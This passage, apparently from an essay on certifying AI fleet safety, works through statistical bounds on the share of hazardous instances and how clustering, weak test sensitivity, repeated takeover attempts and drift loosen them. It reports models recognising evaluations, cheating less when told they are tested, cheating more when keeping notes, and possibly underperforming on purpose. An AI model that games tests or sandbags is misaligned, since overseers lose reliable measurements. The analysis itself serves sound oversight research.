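Suppose the million assistants belong to 10,000 business tenants with 100 each, and all the assistants of one tenant share an adapter. To save effort, the company picks 30 tenants at random and tests all their assistants. That makes 3,000 clean tests, but if the adapter alone determines the result, the company has really made only 30 observations, and the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

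If 5% of the tenants had a hazardous adapter, 50,000 assistants would be hazardous, but a random sample of 30 tenants would still include no hazardous adapter 21% of the time. The company would then publish a bound of 0.1% when the true share was 5%.

The 9.5% bound is the worst case. If a hazardous adapter makes only half of a tenant's assistants hazardous, because the others lack the right memory, 100 tests would almost certainly expose it, and the bound on assistants is about 4.8%. If adapters make no difference, the 0.1% bound is correct. A company that doesn't know how much adapters matter should report 9.5%.

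If the company had drawn the 3,000 assistants at random from the full list, they would have come from about 2,600 tenants, and the 0.1% bound would hold despite the shared adapters.

If a fleet has only 30 tenants, a random sample of 3,000 instances would almost certainly include every adapter, so the bound is sound for the current fleet. But when a 31st tenant signs up, the company has tested only 30 adapters. If the adapter determines the result and none of those 30 was hazardous, a uniform prior gives the new one a 1 in 32 chance of being hazardous.

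Dependence is also a problem for agents that work in stages. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* finds that multiplying the stages' separate reliabilities can overstate how often the whole job succeeds, while a lower bound that holds under any dependence between stages is often exactly zero.

### Tests that miss hazardous instances

Sensitivity, s, is the chance that a test flags an instance that truly is above the threshold. With imperfect sensitivity, each draw yields an exceedance with probability s · p rather than p, so

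P(clean sample) = (1 − s · p)^n

and the upper bound is the ordinary one divided by s. A test that finds half of the hazardous instances doubles the bound, from 0.1% to 0.2% for 3,000 clean tests.

To measure s, the company can build instances it knows are above the threshold and mix them with the others. If the test flags all 20 of them, s is at least 83% with 97.5% confidence. Combining this with the 97.5% bound for 3,000 clean tests gives an upper bound of 0.123% / 0.83, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence overall. This assumes that real hazardous instances are no harder to detect than the planted ones, which is doubtful if the company made the planted ones from textbook hacking exercises.

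The commonest cause of low sensitivity is probably too few attempts. Suppose the company changes its threshold and calls an instance hazardous if it has at least a 10% chance of taking over a practice network in one attempt. An instance with exactly that chance succeeds at least once in five attempts only 41% of the time:

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

The table gives the upper bound if no attempt succeeds, first for a sample of 3,000 instances and then for a budget of 15,000 total attempts.

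| Attempts per instance | Sensitivity | Bound with 3,000 instances | Bound with 15,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.00% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.15% | 0.31% |
| 29 | 95% | 0.10% | 0.61% |

More attempts per instance lower the bound if the number of instances is fixed. If the total number of attempts is fixed at 15,000, the bound is lowest when 15,000 instances get one attempt each, because further attempts by the same instance often repeat a success the company has already seen. In practice, copying an instance also takes resources, so a few attempts each may be the best compromise. Under any of these plans, the company has to divide 3/n by the sensitivity. If it gave 15,000 instances one attempt each and reported 3/n, its bound of 0.02% would be ten times too low.

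### What a clean record proves about repeated attempts

In a published evaluation, two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed ten times at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate their limits on repeated attempts from the highest success rate consistent with those failures.

If the success rate were p at every milestone, 40 failures would occur with probability (1 − p)^40. This falls to 2.5% at p = 8.8%, the highest common rate that the record doesn't rule out at 97.5% confidence. An agent that has to start again after every failure needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. In a campaign of B attempts, such a run can end in B − 3 places, so

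P(task completed) ≤ (B − 3) · 0.088^4

This gives the limit of 169 attempts for a 1% risk. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for the attempts used in failed runs raises the limit to 185. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere in the campaign, so its limit is only 10.

The gap grows with the number of attempts in the campaign. For a million attempts, showing that the chance of completing a four-milestone task is at most 0.01% takes about 1,200 failures in testing if the agent always starts over, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress. A company needs to know how much progress an attacker loses after a failed break-in before it can interpret a test with no successes. A short test may be enough if a failed attempt locks the attacker out, but not if a stolen password still works the next day.

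The proof also requires that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceed the rate in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. An agent that learns from its failures violates this assumption, and an instance with its own memory may learn in this way.

Multiplying the success rates at each milestone also underestimates the chance of completing a task when the same cause lets the agent pass more than one milestone. Suppose 1% of networks run a program with a flaw that lets the agent pass both milestones of a task on the first try, and the agent fails on all other networks. If each test uses a fresh network, the measured success rate will be 1% at each milestone. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.01% chance that the agent completes the task in two attempts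 on one network, but the true chance is 1%.

### Models that recognise a test

A capable instance might also notice that it is being tested and hold back. Evidence that models notice is accumulating quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that in 96% of episodes in one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

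The 96% is the share of episodes in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it then acted differently. It does not mean that the sensitivity was 4%.

Older models could already tell tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test. Given one test record and one record of real use, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. Because the study asked models to make this judgment, it doesn't show how often they make it unprompted.

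It is much less clear how much recognizing a test changes the results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's audit found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or nothing in Anthropic's report on whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

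*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a few days' work by one blogger, provides the clearest measurement so far. peralice gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than deliberate failure on a capability test. Still, a model that behaves better when it believes it is being tested might also hide a skill that it expects testers to worry about.

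If half of the hazardous instances perform below their ability when tested, the upper bound doubles. If nine in ten do, it is ten times as high, and if all do, clean tests give no bound, however many are run. Repeating the test on the same instance doesn't help, because an instance that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again. Instances in one fleet share a base model, so they may all start to underperform after a single update. Planted hazardous instances reveal the problem only if they underperform as the real ones would.

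To check whether instances deliberately underperform, a company can copy peralice's method and run the same instances with and without an explicit statement that this is a test. A lower score with the statement is a clear warning. Equal scores are weaker evidence, because the instances may have recognised the test both times. For now, the published result should state that it assumes instances do not deliberately underperform.

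### How the bound ages

The bound describes the fleet on the day of sampling, and the instances keep changing afterwards. Suppose a share r of the instances below the threshold crosses it each month and none goes back. After t months, the bound b has become

1 − (1 − b) · (1 − r)^t

which is roughly b + r · t while the numbers are small. For 3,000 clean tests, b starts at 0.0998%:

| Share crossing each month | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
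|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.40% | 1.29% |
| 1% | 1.10% | 3.07% | 11.4% |

These rates are assumptions, since nobody seems to have published a measured rate. Suppose 0.1% of instances cross the threshold each month. If a company tests 36,000 instances in January and finds none above the threshold, its upper bound on the share above it is 0.008% that day and 1.2% a year later. Testing 3,000 instances every month instead, and again finding none, would keep the bound at or below 0.2% all year.

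Behaviour, at least, can change within days. Liang and colleagues gave agents the legitimate task of repairing outdated software tests and had them keep notes over ten sessions. With those notes, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the tasks in a coding benchmark, up from 29%, while Fable 5 barely changed. Reading the notes is not a reliable substitute for testing again, because in their experiments on skipped confirmations, ratings of how far a note went beyond the user's instruction did not consistently predict unsafe actions.

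To measure the crossing rate, the company can test the same 3,000 instances again a month later. If all are still clean, the rate for that month was at most 0.1%. The second test also renews the bound, except for accounts opened since the first test. But the rate can jump when the company adds a tool or releases a new base model, and there is then no known basis for applying the old bound to the fleet. In Ma and Zhao's audits, likewise, a licence to rely on a model expires when someone retrains the model or the candidates drift.

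Engineers who screen power grids for overloads have the same problem. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) explains that a certificate based on past data can fail because the grid's controller keeps changing the grid's operating conditions. Correcting the old data would require knowing how much those conditions had changed, which the engineers don't know. The paper proposes taking a fresh sample from current operation.

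### Whether to publish a bound with unverified premises

These errors add up. Suppose the company has 3,000 clean results, could not reach 2% of the fleet, and gave each instance five attempts, and that 0.1% of instances have crossed the threshold in each of the three months since testing. The bound for the instances within reach is 0.54%, and adding the missing 2% brings the total to 2.5%. Even if no instance held back, this is 25 times the 0.1% that 3/n gives.

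A critic can reasonably say that publishing 0.1% in such a case is worse than publishing nothing, because readers tend to trust a precise figure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have a similar worry about their own method. They name its use for "unconditional safety claims" as the main risk, and note that the certified number of attempts can change substantially when an assumption changes.

Levy and Perl argue for publishing because regulators now rely on substitutes, such as oversight logs and appointed officers, that don't show how often a system fails. They say that fixing the acceptable failure rate and a range of test conditions in advance would make the accepted risk explicit and "therefore more honest". They also expect that everyone would then know exactly what level of risk remained, but the example shows that readers would know this only if the premises held.

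*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* defines a certificate as a bound together with its assumptions and its scope, which includes the model version. The certificate does not apply outside that scope, so it does not carry over to an upgraded model.

For a fleet, the list of assumptions should include numbers wherever possible. If a report only notes that the result "assumes full coverage", readers can't tell whether the gap is 0.01% or 2%. In the example, the coverage gap accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 percentage points, and the company could have found it by counting accounts. The company can also put limits on sensitivity and the crossing rate, but that takes extra tests.

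Unlike the other assumptions, deliberate underperformance can't yet be given a defensible number. If a company suspects that its instances underperform deliberately, it should say that the result bounds the share that showed the capability in the test, not the share that has it. This claim is weaker, but an outsider who doubts one of the listed numbers can still replace it and recalculate the bound, which is impossible with an oversight log.
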